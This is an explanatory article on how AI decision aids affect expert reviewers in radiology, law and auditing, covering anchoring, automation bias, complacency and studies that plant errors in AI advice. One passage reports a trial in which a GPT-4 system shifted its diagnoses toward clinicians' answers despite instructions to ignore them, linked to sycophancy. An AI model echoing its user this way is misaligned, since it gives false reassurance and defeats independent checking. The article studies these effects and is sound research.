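# How AI assistance shifts responsibility and skill in expert review work

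## Expert review and the two kinds of decision aid

In expert review, a trained person examines a case, document or output and signs a judgment about it. Doctors, lawyers and auditors have long done this with help from colleagues and reference books, and many now also use software that reads the same scan or file and offers a diagnosis, a risk score or a list of points to check. These tools differ in how much of the answer they supply. A recommendation-style aid gives the reviewer an answer, such as a diagnosis, score or draft, with or without an explanation. A question-style aid asks questions, flags a point for attention or sets out evidence, and leaves the answer to the reviewer. Researchers face the same choice between the two kinds of aid in scalable oversight, the study of how people, usually with AI help, can judge the work of AI systems that are better than they are at the task.

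### What the expert signs for

When a radiologist reads a mammogram, the US mammography rule in the eCFR (the online edition of federal regulations) requires a written report that names the interpreting physician and gives one overall assessment. The main grades run from "Negative" through "Probably Benign" and "Suspicious" to "Highly Suggestive of Malignancy". "Suspicious" means that the findings don't look fully characteristic of breast cancer but indicate a definite probability of it. The radiologist therefore vouches for a degree of suspicion, and that judgment can be sound even if a biopsy later finds no cancer. If the grade is "Suspicious" or "Highly Suggestive of Malignancy", the clinic has seven days instead of thirty to send the patient a plain-language summary.

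Physicians often rely on other people's observations when making a diagnosis. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) followed six intensive care teams on their morning rounds. Nurses and trainees reported on each patient and proposed a plan, the group discussed it, and the attending physician (the senior doctor in charge) or an advanced practice provider approved it. One patient record in the study describes a woman in her fifties, eight hours into her stay, with low blood pressure and no urine output. The cause could have been sepsis (in which the body's response to an infection injures its own tissues), liver failure, or both. Whoever approves a plan for her takes responsibility for a working diagnosis and the treatment based on it before anyone can know whether a different plan would have been better for her.

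A lawyer who signs a brief in a US federal court certifies having checked it. According to Richmond's *The Deceptively Simple Rule 11 Signature Requirement* (2025), the signature certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, the lawyer believes the legal arguments have a basis in law and the factual claims have support. The Supreme Court has read the signature as a statement that the signer "personally has applied his own judgment". On that wording, a lawyer who signed without looking at the citations would fall short even if the citations were sound. The American Bar Association, in its opinion on generative AI, likewise expects lawyers to review machine output, including citations, according to Business Law Today's *ABA Ethics Opinion on Generative AI Offers Useful Framework*.

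An auditor judging fraud risk works towards a signed opinion on a company's accounts. Under PCAOB's *AS 2401*, the fraud standard of the US regulator for audits of listed companies, the auditor seeks reasonable assurance, which is high but not absolute, that the accounts contain no material misstatement from error or fraud. The auditor does not determine whether fraud legally occurred. The clues are ambiguous. A missing contract may point to fraud or bad filing, and colluding managers can make false evidence persuasive. The standard therefore calls for "a questioning mind", and PCAOB's *Fraud Risk Resources* traces this duty from the decision to accept a client to the final opinion. The accountancy profession's new standard, SAS No. 151, adds more specific fraud requirements but keeps the goal of reasonable assurance, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Auditing Board OKs New Standard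 Clarifying Auditors’ Role in Detecting Fraud*.

The four jobs differ in how soon anyone can tell a good judgment from a bad one. A lawyer can look up a citation in a minute. A biopsy may later show whether a mammogram was read correctly. A patient's recovery does not show that another treatment would have done worse, and a well-hidden fraud may never surface. In the other three jobs, unlike the lawyer's, a reviewer often has to decide whether to trust an aid without being able to check on the spot whether it is right.

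### From the bare answer to the open question

Zhang (2025), in *Using Imperfect AI to Support High-Stakes Decisions*, calls the usual design "recommendation-centric": the tool's main function is to produce a finished recommendation, which the user accepts or rejects. There is a good deal of room between that and a tool that only asks questions. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, works through the example of a skin lesion that might be basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer. Applied to that lesion, seven aids along the range would look roughly like this:

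| Type of aid | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|
| Bare answer | "Basal cell carcinoma" |
| Answer with an explanation | "Basal cell carcinoma", plus the features that led the model to it |
| Answer after the expert's own | Nothing until the reviewer records a diagnosis, then "Basal cell carcinoma" |
| Critique of the expert's answer | Objections to the diagnosis that the reviewer has proposed |
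| Evidence for and against | For carcinoma: colour, scarring, occasional bleeding. Against: asymmetric shape, itching, recent colour change. The same for any other diagnosis the reviewer picks |
| Attention flag | A mark on one part of the image, with no diagnosis |
| Open question | "What else could explain the change in colour?" |

The top of the table is clearly recommendation-style and the bottom clearly question-style. The middle needs more care.

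An explanation usually supports only the tool's answer. Miller points out that it can show a reviewer why the tool ranked carcinoma above melanoma, but does not help a reviewer who wants to hear the case for melanoma. Cognitive forcing is a design step that makes users think before accepting advice, such as a compulsory wait or withholding the tool's answer until the reviewer has recorded their own. Miller still counts such designs as recommendation-driven, because the reviewer eventually receives the tool's answer and an explanation of only that answer.

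Critique is harder to classify. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) describes AI agents that play devil's advocate in a discussion by raising critical questions or counterpoints. If an agent objects to every conclusion, its objections don't indicate a verdict. But if it objects only when the model's output differs from the reviewer's conclusion, each objection to a yes-or-no answer amounts to a recommendation.

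In Miller's own proposal, "evaluative AI", the reviewer chooses which diagnosis to explore and the tool supplies evidence for and against it. The version in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) shows the evidence only on request. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) builds the idea on a "weight of evidence" framework and compares it under controlled conditions with recommendations and with explanations alone. Even this design can partly reveal the tool's answer. Miller's prototype highlights three of seven possible diagnoses at the start, and a reviewer who trusts the shortlist may never look at the other four.

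Flags direct attention without stating a conclusion. Zhang describes a pathology tool that leads the reader to potentially interesting areas of an image, whereas a conventional tool would label the image as cancerous or not. But a mark on a mammogram still suggests a conclusion, and the absence of a mark may too. *Conversational Decision Support for Information Search Under Uncertainty* (2026) mentions the designs that leave the most to the expert, which ask probing questions suited to the context and do little of the analysis themselves.

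A tool's interface can also make it look like the wrong kind of decision aid. One of the sepsis interfaces that Sivaraman and colleagues built displayed no recommended plan. The physician selected a treatment and saw the risk among similar patients who had received it. But a physician could click through the options to work out which one the model would recommend.

### Errors and reliance

Reviewers can make two kinds of mistake with any of these tools. A commission error is following wrong machine advice, as when a radiologist calls back a healthy woman because the software marked a harmless spot. An omission error is missing something because the machine did not flag it. Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice.

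Those terms describe what happened, while anchoring, automation bias and complacency describe why. Anchoring is the influence of a first answer on a later judgment, even when that answer is wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence. Complacency is checking a machine less when it is usually right, for example by not opening the file. Anchoring can affect even a reviewer who checks everything, by shifting their judgment towards the machine's figure.

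Crossing the quality of the advice with the reviewer's response gives four cells:

| | Reviewer follows the advice | Reviewer rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance (a commission error) | Appropriate self-reliance |

Accuracy adds together the cases where a reviewer follows correct advice and the cases where they overrule wrong advice, so it cannot distinguish good reliance from bad. Suppose a tool reads 100 mammograms, each needing a yes or no on further tests, and gets 80 right. Dr A follows it every time and scores 80, but catches none of its mistakes. Dr B also scores 80, by overruling 10 of the tool's 20 wrong answers and 10 of its 80 right ones.

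In general, if *p* is the share of cases in which the tool is right, *u* the rate of under-reliance when it is right and *o* the rate of over-reliance when it is wrong, then for a yes-or-no decision

accuracy = *p*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *o*).

For Dr A, *u* is 0 and *o* is 1. For Dr B, *u* is 0.125 and *o* is 0.5. If the clinic changes its scanners and the tool's accuracy falls to 60%, while both doctors keep their habits, Dr A's accuracy drops to 60% and Dr B's to about 73%. If the tool improves to 95% instead, Dr A reaches 95% and Dr B about 86%. Dr B is better at detecting bad advice in every version, but Dr B's patients do worse when the tool is good enough.

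The four cells have a limitation too, because they don't show whether a reviewer who agrees with the tool followed it or already had the same answer. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of reliance and found that 16 reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 over-reliance and 8 under-reliance. They also present a more detailed table that includes the person's first answer, which gives eight combinations. Newer measures use this table to count only the cases where the first answer differed from the advice, or where the person switched from a wrong first answer to correct advice.

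Those measures require people to answer before they see the advice, which is itself a form of cognitive forcing, and 20 of the 22 studies had them do so. Much of the evidence on reliance therefore comes from people who had already committed to an answer, and it may not apply to reviewers who see the machine's answer from the start. Most of the studies also tested novices, which seriously limits what they can show about experts such as radiologists or auditors.

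Scoring by outcome has other problems. Zhang, drawing on earlier work by Fok and Weld, notes that following a highly reliable tool can be sensible even when the tool turns out to be wrong. Reviewers also do not always simply follow or reject advice. In an experiment reported in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026), physicians often chose a treatment next to the recommended one, which a two-by-two table cannot record. The table can include omission errors only if the tool's silence counts as advice.

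### Three outcomes that come apart

When someone claims that an aid helps experts, it is worth asking which of three things has improved.

Accuracy with the aid is how often the reviewer is right when using it. Most reliance studies measure this, and it is what today's patient or client cares about. Unaided performance is how well a person does the task without the aid. It matters when the system is down, and the same knowledge may let a reviewer notice that a working system has gone wrong. Deskilling is a fall in unaided performance after a period of using an aid. Never-skilling is a trainee's failure to acquire a skill because an aid did the work from the start. A before-and-after test will not detect never-skilling, since the trainee had no skill to lose.

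The remaining outcome is responsibility for the result, which can stay with the same person even when the work moves elsewhere. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports a Delaware case in which a federal magistrate judge found that three lawyers had breached professional rules over a brief containing authorities that AI had invented. One of them, the local counsel, had received the filing at the last minute but still took responsibility for its errors.

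An aid can easily improve one of these and harm another. Dr A reads mammograms very accurately with the 95% tool but gets little practice at reading them alone. A tool that withheld its answer might keep Dr A in practice but result in some missed cancers this year. A drafting tool might help a lawyer write a better brief in less time but leave the lawyer responsible for research done by someone else's software. No single score can show which aid is better, because the gains and losses may fall on different people. For example, a tool might help this year's patients but harm the future patients of a doctor who trained with it.

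### The dispute over format

Miller puts the case against recommendations as a choice between two friends. Bluster always tells you the right decision and then why, confident or not. Prudence asks what you are proposing and gives you the evidence for and against it. When Miller put the choice to an audience of more than 100 people, three preferred Bluster. (This is a result about taste. Miller also cites experiments in which people liked cognitive forcing least, although it reduced over-reliance somewhat.)

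The argument behind the parable is that the format itself causes over-reliance. A recommendation fixes the reviewer's attention on one hypothesis and the explanation then gives reasons for it, so the reviewer may never develop an alternative. Zhang describes this as backward reasoning, in which the reviewer starts from a finished answer and tries to work out whether the case supports it. This adds a task to the original one. In a hard case, the reviewer has no answer of their own and so has little to check the recommendation against. Support for forward reasoning would instead help with the steps toward a decision, such as gathering and comparing evidence.

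Supporters of recommendations start from the interests of the patient or client. If a tool is right more often than the reviewer, the patient or client loses out whenever a right answer goes unused, and a design that withholds the answer builds in that loss. Reviewers also need time to work through evidence and questions. Miller concedes much of this, accepting that recommendations may be best for decisions at scale and reserving evaluative AI for infrequent, higher-stakes decisions where the reviewer has time to explore. Recommendations also have some experimental support. Sivaraman and colleagues found that critical care physicians chose better with a single recommended treatment than with a list of treatments to avoid, though no format differed significantly from having no aid. Zhang takes a middle position, that a recommendation can be useful if it comes once the reviewer's own reasoning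 is well under way.

Much of the disagreement depends on whether reviewers can recognise bad advice. If they can, a wrong recommendation wastes little more than their time, and withholding the right ones is hard to defend. Otherwise, the result depends on how often the tool is right in the cases where people rely on it, and good average accuracy gives little reassurance about those cases. The sepsis model in the physicians' experiment had improved on the original clinicians' decisions across thousands of past patients, but it did significantly worse in complex cases, where doctors most want help.

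## How a machine's answer pulls an expert's judgment towards it

Researchers can test whether reviewers recognise bad advice by planting wrong answers in a tool and counting how many the reviewers accept. Doctors are convenient subjects because old scans and case histories often come with a confirmed diagnosis. In several of these experiments, even specialists shifted their judgments a long way towards the wrong answers. The overall harm depends on how well the same people would have done without the tool, which some of the experiments did not measure.

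### How a first answer takes hold

Suppose a radiologist opens a mammogram that software has already graded "Suspicious". Anchoring would work in four steps. First, the radiologist sees the grade before forming a view and so starts from "Suspicious". Second, the radiologist looks for features that would justify the grade and finds a slightly irregular edge, as people often do when they look for one. Third, the radiologist gives less weight to evidence against the grade, such as an identical patch on a scan from three years ago. Finally, the radiologist becomes more confident because the two opinions seem to agree. But the software's grade shaped the radiologist's opinion, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between two people who read the scan separately.

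Most experiments record only what the machine showed and what the person concluded, because the steps in between are harder to observe. Eye-tracking gives a hint about them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that radiologists looked more briefly at mammograms that AI had wrongly cleared, though this could reflect less checking rather than a biased search.

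Confidence is easier to measure. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents graded mammograms and then reassessed them after seeing an AI system's output. They changed the grade in 9.7% of readings and their stated confidence in 19.2%, far more often upwards than downwards. Many residents therefore kept their answer and became surer of it. (Some of this may have nothing to do with AI. The study had no group that read the scans twice without it, and a second look can raise confidence too.)

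### Mammograms with planted errors

In an early controlled study, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast imaging. Each mammogram had a suggested grade, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong.

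| Readers | Correct grade when the suggestion was right | Correct grade when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestions were right, the three groups were almost equally accurate. Experience made a visible difference only when the suggestion was wrong, and even then the very experienced readers got fewer than half of the grades right. That group had only five readers, compared with eleven in each of the others, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the radiological society that publishes the journal.

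Inexperienced readers were especially likely to follow a suggested grade that was too high. On the study's measure of this bias, they averaged 4.0, moderately experienced readers 2.4, and very experienced readers 1.2. In a screening clinic, a grade that is too high can lead to further tests for a healthy woman.

The system's suggestions were right for 28 of the 40 test mammograms and wrong for 12. Across all 40, the rates in the table imply scores of about 62% for inexperienced readers, 64% for moderately experienced readers and 71% for very experienced ones. Copying every suggestion would have scored 70%. The inexperienced readers did worse than that because they accepted most of the system's errors and also disagreed with some of its correct grades.

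According to the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers acknowledged that they had not compared aided reading with reading without AI, so the results do not show that the readers would have done better alone. The 60-point gap for inexperienced readers therefore combines the help they got from right suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. The suggestions were also simulated, and a real system's errors might be easier or harder to spot.

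*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a smaller study, did include the missing comparison. Nine readers assessed 20 scans of blood vessels in the brain, once with AI and once without. In some of the scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery wall). Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. For moderately experienced readers, the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19.

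The drop among inexperienced readers is much better evidence of harm than the gap in Dratsch's table, because the same readers saw the same scans both ways. The result for the very experienced readers is encouraging, but thirty readings are too few to establish that they are unaffected, and the mammogram results suggest otherwise. Experience seems to weaken the pull by an amount that varies with the task.

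### Trained physicians who could ignore the advice

A natural response is to teach doctors how AI fails. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2026) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had already received such training. Their 20-hour course covered what large language models (the systems behind chatbots) can do, how to write instructions for them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each physician then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations.

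Half of the physicians could consult the original recommendations. The other half could consult a version in which the researchers had planted serious errors in the advice for three of the six cases. Assessors who did not know each physician's group scored the quality of the reasoning. Physicians offered sound advice averaged 84.9%, and those offered flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The first-choice diagnosis was correct 90.5% of the time in the group offered sound advice and 76.1% of the time in the other group.

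A wrong recommendation had a larger effect on those who read it than those averages show. Only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, and half of the cases in the flawed group contained no planted error. If the 14-point loss came entirely from the three altered cases, the loss on those cases averaged 28 points, including physicians who never consulted ChatGPT.

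Like the mammogram experiment, though, this trial compared good advice with partly bad advice and had no group without AI. It therefore shows that errors in the advice lowered performance, but not whether access to ChatGPT itself did. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) concludes that the evidence that reliance on AI can impair performance comes from single studies or limited designs, and does not establish how large or lasting the effects are.

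The training likely didn't protect them better because knowing a chatbot's general faults does not tell a physician which of six plausible answers is wrong. General warnings have the same weakness. *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026), a randomized trial of that disclaimer, found that it did not change medical students' diagnostic behaviour.

More specific warnings have worked better. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 AI-trained physicians worked through six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice again contained errors in three of the cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. The researchers derived these ratings from three different language models. That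 group scored 7.6 points higher than the other group (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The trial tested the two cues together, so we can't tell which one worked. The traffic light looks more promising because it pointed to particular cases. But it is also a machine's answer, in this case about whether to trust another machine, and it would give false reassurance whenever the three models made the same mistake as ChatGPT.

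### When a fallible aid still helps

An aid that sometimes misleads people can still leave them better off on average. Whether it does depends on four quantities. Let *a* be the share of cases in which the aid is right, *U* the reviewer's accuracy without it, *R* their accuracy when its advice is right and *W* their accuracy when its advice is wrong. With the aid, the reviewer's overall accuracy is

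*aR* + (1 − *a*)*W*.

The aid breaks even when this equals *U*. Calling that value *a*\*, we get

*a*\**R* + (1 − *a*\*)*W* = *U*

*a*\*(*R* − *W*) = *U* − *W*

*a*\* = (*U* − *W*)/(*R* − *W*).

If the aid is right less often than *a*\*, the reviewer would do better with it switched off. The top of the fraction is the accuracy that a reviewer loses when the advice is wrong. The bottom is that loss plus the gain when the advice is right. An aid whose errors cost twice as much as its right answers gain therefore has to be right two-thirds of the time to break even. (For a yes-or-no decision, *R* is one minus the rate of under-reliance, and *W* is one minus the rate of over-reliance.)

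Dratsch and colleagues measured *R* and *W*. We have to assume *U*, because their study had no unaided arm. If it was 70% for everyone, the break-even accuracy for very experienced readers is

(70 − 45.5)/(82.3 − 45.5) = 24.5/36.8, or about 67%.

For inexperienced readers, the same calculation gives 50.2/59.9, or about 84%. The suggestions in the test were right 70% of the time, so on this assumption they slightly helped the veterans and harmed the beginners. But the answer is very sensitive to the assumption:

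| Readers | Break-even if *U* = 60% | Break-even if *U* = 70% | Break-even if *U* = 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 67% | 84% | 92% |
| Moderately experienced | 62% | 80% | 89% |
| Very experienced | 39% | 67% | 80% |

The three groups also probably wouldn't have scored the same without help. Suppose inexperienced readers get 60% right alone and very experienced readers get 80%. The break-even points are then 67% and 94%, which reverses the ranking. Because inexperienced readers are less accurate alone, they now gain from a mediocre aid, while very experienced readers need an excellent one. Inexperienced readers may be easier to mislead, but a hospital can't decide who should have the tool from that finding alone.

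The formula has other limitations. It treats *R* and *W* as fixed, but complacency may lower *W* as *a* goes up. It gives a missed cancer and an unnecessary recall equal weight. It also uses a single average for *U*, so it ignores which scans the tool gets wrong. Bad advice does little harm on scans that the radiologist would have misread anyway, but much more on scans that the radiologist finds easy.

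A study that records people's answers both with and without the aid avoids most of this guesswork. *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department* reports both sets of answers for inexperienced residents reading children's X-rays. Without AI, they diagnosed 87.5% of patients correctly. With it, they corrected a wrong diagnosis in 4.1% of patients and abandoned a right one in 1.5%, for a net gain of 2.6 percentage points. Missed fractures fell from 129 to 100. The tool clearly did more good than harm overall, although the patients in the 1.5% would have been better off without it.

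### What an explanation adds

Explanations might help reviewers accept right answers and catch wrong ones, but they might also make wrong answers more persuasive. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) compared several explanation formats in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 US radiologists, who had an average of nearly 14 years' medical experience, 20 real cases each. Every case had a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. The radiologists had to write a diagnosis in their own words rather than pick one from a list.

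One group worked without AI. The others received output from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, or step-by-step reasoning that led to a single diagnosis. The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in the output.

| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | How often radiologists gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it was wrong |
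|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five | 65% for the first item, 80% for the whole list | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63–80% (first item) |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

(The ranges in the last column depend on whether the explanation was correct.)

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians judge whether GPT-4 is right. The comparison with the ranked list supports this, but the comparison with the bare diagnosis is less convincing. Radiologists who saw the reasoning gave GPT-4's wrong diagnosis about as often as those who saw a diagnosis with hardly any explanation. They did follow correct diagnoses more often, at least 91% of the time compared with 81% to 90%. The step-by-step prompt also made GPT-4 more accurate, so these radiologists had better advice to follow.

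The researchers tried to separate the effect of better answers from the effect of better checking. When they kept only the cases in which GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format, radiologists scored about 90% with the bare diagnosis, 96% with the ranked list and 94% with step-by-step reasoning, so step-by-step reasoning no longer came out ahead. Spitzer and colleagues reply that this restriction excludes the cases where AI support made the most difference, and a separate analysis that controlled for the correctness of the advice still favoured step-by-step reasoning. Both points are reasonable, but some of the 12-point gain probably came from better answers.

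Radiologists accepted wrong answers most often when the machine gave a ranked list. This is the more surprising result, because doctors learn to list alternative diagnoses to avoid fixing on the first idea, and a machine's list might be expected to help in the same way. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look complete, so a doctor stops thinking about a sixth. The shortlist in Miller's prototype carries the same risk. A simpler explanation is that many radiologists may have treated the first item on the list as a recommendation.

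People with less knowledge have less to check an explanation against. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested 111 medical students on questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. One third saw no explanation, one third saw correct AI-generated explanations and one third saw misleading ones. *Study: AI misinformation 'significantly' lowers diagnostic accuracy in novice medical students* (Solan, 2026) reports that the misleading explanations often used accurate premises to support a wrong conclusion.

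Students answered 21% of the questions correctly without an explanation, 23% with a correct one and 9% with a misleading one. In the misleading group, 70% of the wrong answers were the option the explanation favoured, compared with 25% in the group without explanations. Average confidence, on a three-point scale, rose from 1.42 to about 1.9 with either kind of explanation. Students who had seen misleading explanations were about as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. This is an extreme form of the last step of anchoring, because their confidence no longer indicated whether they were right.

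A score of 21% is close to the 20% that guessing would produce on questions with five options, so the students evidently knew very little about the material. Oddly, students given correct explanations still scored only 23%. They would have scored far higher if they had believed whatever the AI wrote, so blind deference can't explain the whole pattern. The researchers noted that the study may exaggerate the effect of real AI output because every explanation was either fully correct or fully wrong.

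Another 2026 study, by Xu and colleagues, suggests that expertise offers some protection. When an AI system for skin conditions was wrong, a language model's explanation cut lay people's diagnostic accuracy by about 21%, while physicians' accuracy held steady, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. When the AI was right, lay people's accuracy rose by about 13%. But lay people judged whether a mole was cancerous, while physicians listed possible diagnoses, according to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*. One wrong suggestion affects an open-ended list less than a yes-or-no judgment, so some of the apparent protection may come from the difference in tasks.

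### Who should answer first

If anchoring starts when the expert sees the machine's answer, then making the expert answer first, a common form of cognitive forcing, should reduce it. Older imaging research gives some support for this. Fogliato and colleagues studied the order of opinions in radiology in 2022, and work of this kind has found anchoring when AI findings appear before the radiologist's own assessment. But for diagnostic support more generally, Spitzer and colleagues cite findings that suggestions improve accuracy when they arrive before physicians have formed a hypothesis, and help little afterwards.

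Giving physicians a chatbot without prescribing when to use it may help very little. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, had 50 physicians work through up to six difficult cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those with only conventional resources, and the difference was not statistically significant. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

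*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) used the same cases and scoring to test whether a more structured process would help. The researchers built a version of GPT-4 that compared its analysis with the clinician's, set out where the two agreed and disagreed, and criticised each proposed diagnosis. They randomly assigned 70 clinicians to two groups. In one group, the AI gave its opinion first. In the other, clinicians completed the case alone, pasted the case and their answers into the system, and then chose whether to revise their answers.

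Clinicians averaged 85% when they consulted the AI first and 82% when they consulted it after giving their own answer. The 75% score without AI is the average of this second group's initial answers, not of a third group's. The second group's improvement from 75% to 82% therefore includes any gain from looking at the case again.

The three-point difference between the two orders could easily be chance, and the trial was too small to detect a difference of less than about ten points. The AI-first group did score significantly better, by 8.9%, on the decisions that matter most to a patient, the final diagnosis and the next steps. It also took slightly less time per case, although that difference was significant only after the researchers excluded six clinicians who had not followed the instructions.

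The AI's opinion also sometimes led clinicians to a worse answer when they consulted it second, after committing to their own. On those same decisions, scores rose in 52 cases after clinicians saw the AI's opinion and fell in 12 (about 8% of the total). All but one of those falls were by a single point out of four.

More unexpectedly, the AI's output moved towards the clinician's answers, sometimes despite explicit instructions to disregard them. In a sample of 58 cases, Everett and colleagues checked how often the AI's list included all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses. It did so in 3% of cases when the AI answered first and 48% when it was given the clinician's answers first. For recommended next steps, the figures were 24% and 52%. The researchers connect this shift with sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with their users, which training on human ratings can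 encourage.

(By contrast, they did not directly measure clinicians anchoring on the AI. They offer it as a hypothesis for the AI-first group, and the 3% figure gives little sign that clinicians there were copying the machine's list.)

Letting an expert answer first protects them from the AI's influence, but their answer may then influence the AI, and a second opinion is most useful when it is independent. Suppose a doctor answers yes or no in 100 cases and gets 25 wrong, and an AI is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the doctor. The AI would disagree with the doctor on 22 or 23 of those 25 errors. If it instead adopted the doctor's answer half of the time, it would disagree on only about 11, and the doctor would get false reassurance on the other 14.

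A clinic can fairly easily keep a doctor's answer from influencing the model by recording that answer where the model can't read it, running the model on the case alone, and only then comparing the two. Software that reads a scan without receiving the radiologist's opinion already works this way, so older imaging results on whether the doctor or the software should answer first don't carry over neatly to chatbots. With a chatbot, hiding the doctor's answer should be safer than asking the model to ignore it.

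The trial also does not show that AI-first is the better order in general. The AI alone scored close to 90%, well above the unaided clinicians, and nobody had planted errors in its advice. A pull towards a source that is usually right will raise the average score, as the break-even formula implies. The same pull would substantially lower scores on cases like those that Qazi and colleagues altered.

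Answering first also leaves a record of what the clinician thought before seeing the advice, a practical benefit that the average scores do not capture. Because these clinicians had already written down their answers, Everett and colleagues could count the 12 cases that got worse. Similar losses may have occurred in the AI-first group, but they can't be counted without initial answers to compare against.

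## Why reviewers check less when a machine has checked first

Anchoring starts from an answer on the screen, but a reviewer can also go wrong when the screen shows no answer. If software leaves a mammogram unmarked and the radiologist therefore checks it more quickly, both can miss a cancer. This is complacency, and it usually leads to an omission error.

### Where the attention goes

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, reviewed experiments on people who monitor automated systems and explained complacency as a matter of attention. People with several things to do and too little time take attention away from whatever seems least likely to need it, such as a task that a reliable machine already covers. In the experiments, complacency appeared when other tasks competed for attention. It affected experts as well as novices, and simple practice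 did not remove it.

Anchoring can bias even a radiologist who examines the whole scan, whereas complacency affects which parts the radiologist examines. Hiding the machine's answer at first may help with anchoring, but it does little for a radiologist who relaxes because the machine will check the scan next.

*Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) used eye-tracking to show that radiologists who read mammograms with AI support spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. They also detected cancer more accurately. The researchers called this a more efficient search, but according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, they also noted that it may raise concerns about automation bias. Both descriptions can be right, because focusing on marked areas helps when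 the cancer is in one of them and hurts when it is somewhere else.

### One miss in two thousand cases

Suppose 5 in every 1,000 screened women have cancer and the aid misses 10% of those cancers. The reviewer then meets a cancer that the aid has missed once in

1/(0.005 × 0.10) = 2,000 cases.

To see what this teaches, suppose also that the aid leaves 60% of healthy scans unmarked. Over 10,000 scans, the reviewer would see:

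| | Marked | Unmarked |
|---|---|---|
| **Cancer** | 45 | 5 |
| **No cancer** | 3,980 | 5,970 |

Of every 5,975 unmarked scans, 5,970 are healthy. The reviewer gets 45 chances to practise on cancers the aid has marked and only 5 on cancers it has missed. The reviewer learns very little even from those 5 without catching them. When both the aid and the reviewer miss a cancer, the scan seems healthy at the time, and if the cancer surfaces a year later in another clinic, the reviewer may never hear of it.

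The effort is also hard to justify from inside a busy session. Say a thorough search adds a minute to each unmarked scan and finds half of the cancers there. The reviewer would have to search about 2,400 unmarked scans, or 40 hours' worth, to find one. Many people would skim. Research on warning systems, which Alberdi and colleagues discuss in the study described below, suggests that ignoring a hazard when no alarm has sounded isn't necessarily an error, since it may be cost-effective overall. (Whether it is cost-effective here depends on the value of finding that one cancer, and the patient may value it rather differently from the clinic.)

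Even without a machine, people miss a high proportion of targets that appear only rarely (Kunar 2022, *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*). A good aid makes targets even rarer among the cases it leaves unmarked. In the example, cancer appears in 1 in 200 scans overall but only about 1 in 1,200 unmarked scans.

The assumed 10% miss rate is low if the count includes cancers found later. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's mammography system on 115,973 scans from the UK's National Health Service and followed the women for 39 months. The system flagged 54.1% of the cancers, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. Some of the cancers the system missed were probably not visible on the original scan. But even if we counted them all as misses and kept the rate of 5 cancers in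 1,000, the reviewer would see a missed cancer about once in 440 cases instead of once in 2,000, which is still too rare to provide much practice.

### What happened to unmarked cancers

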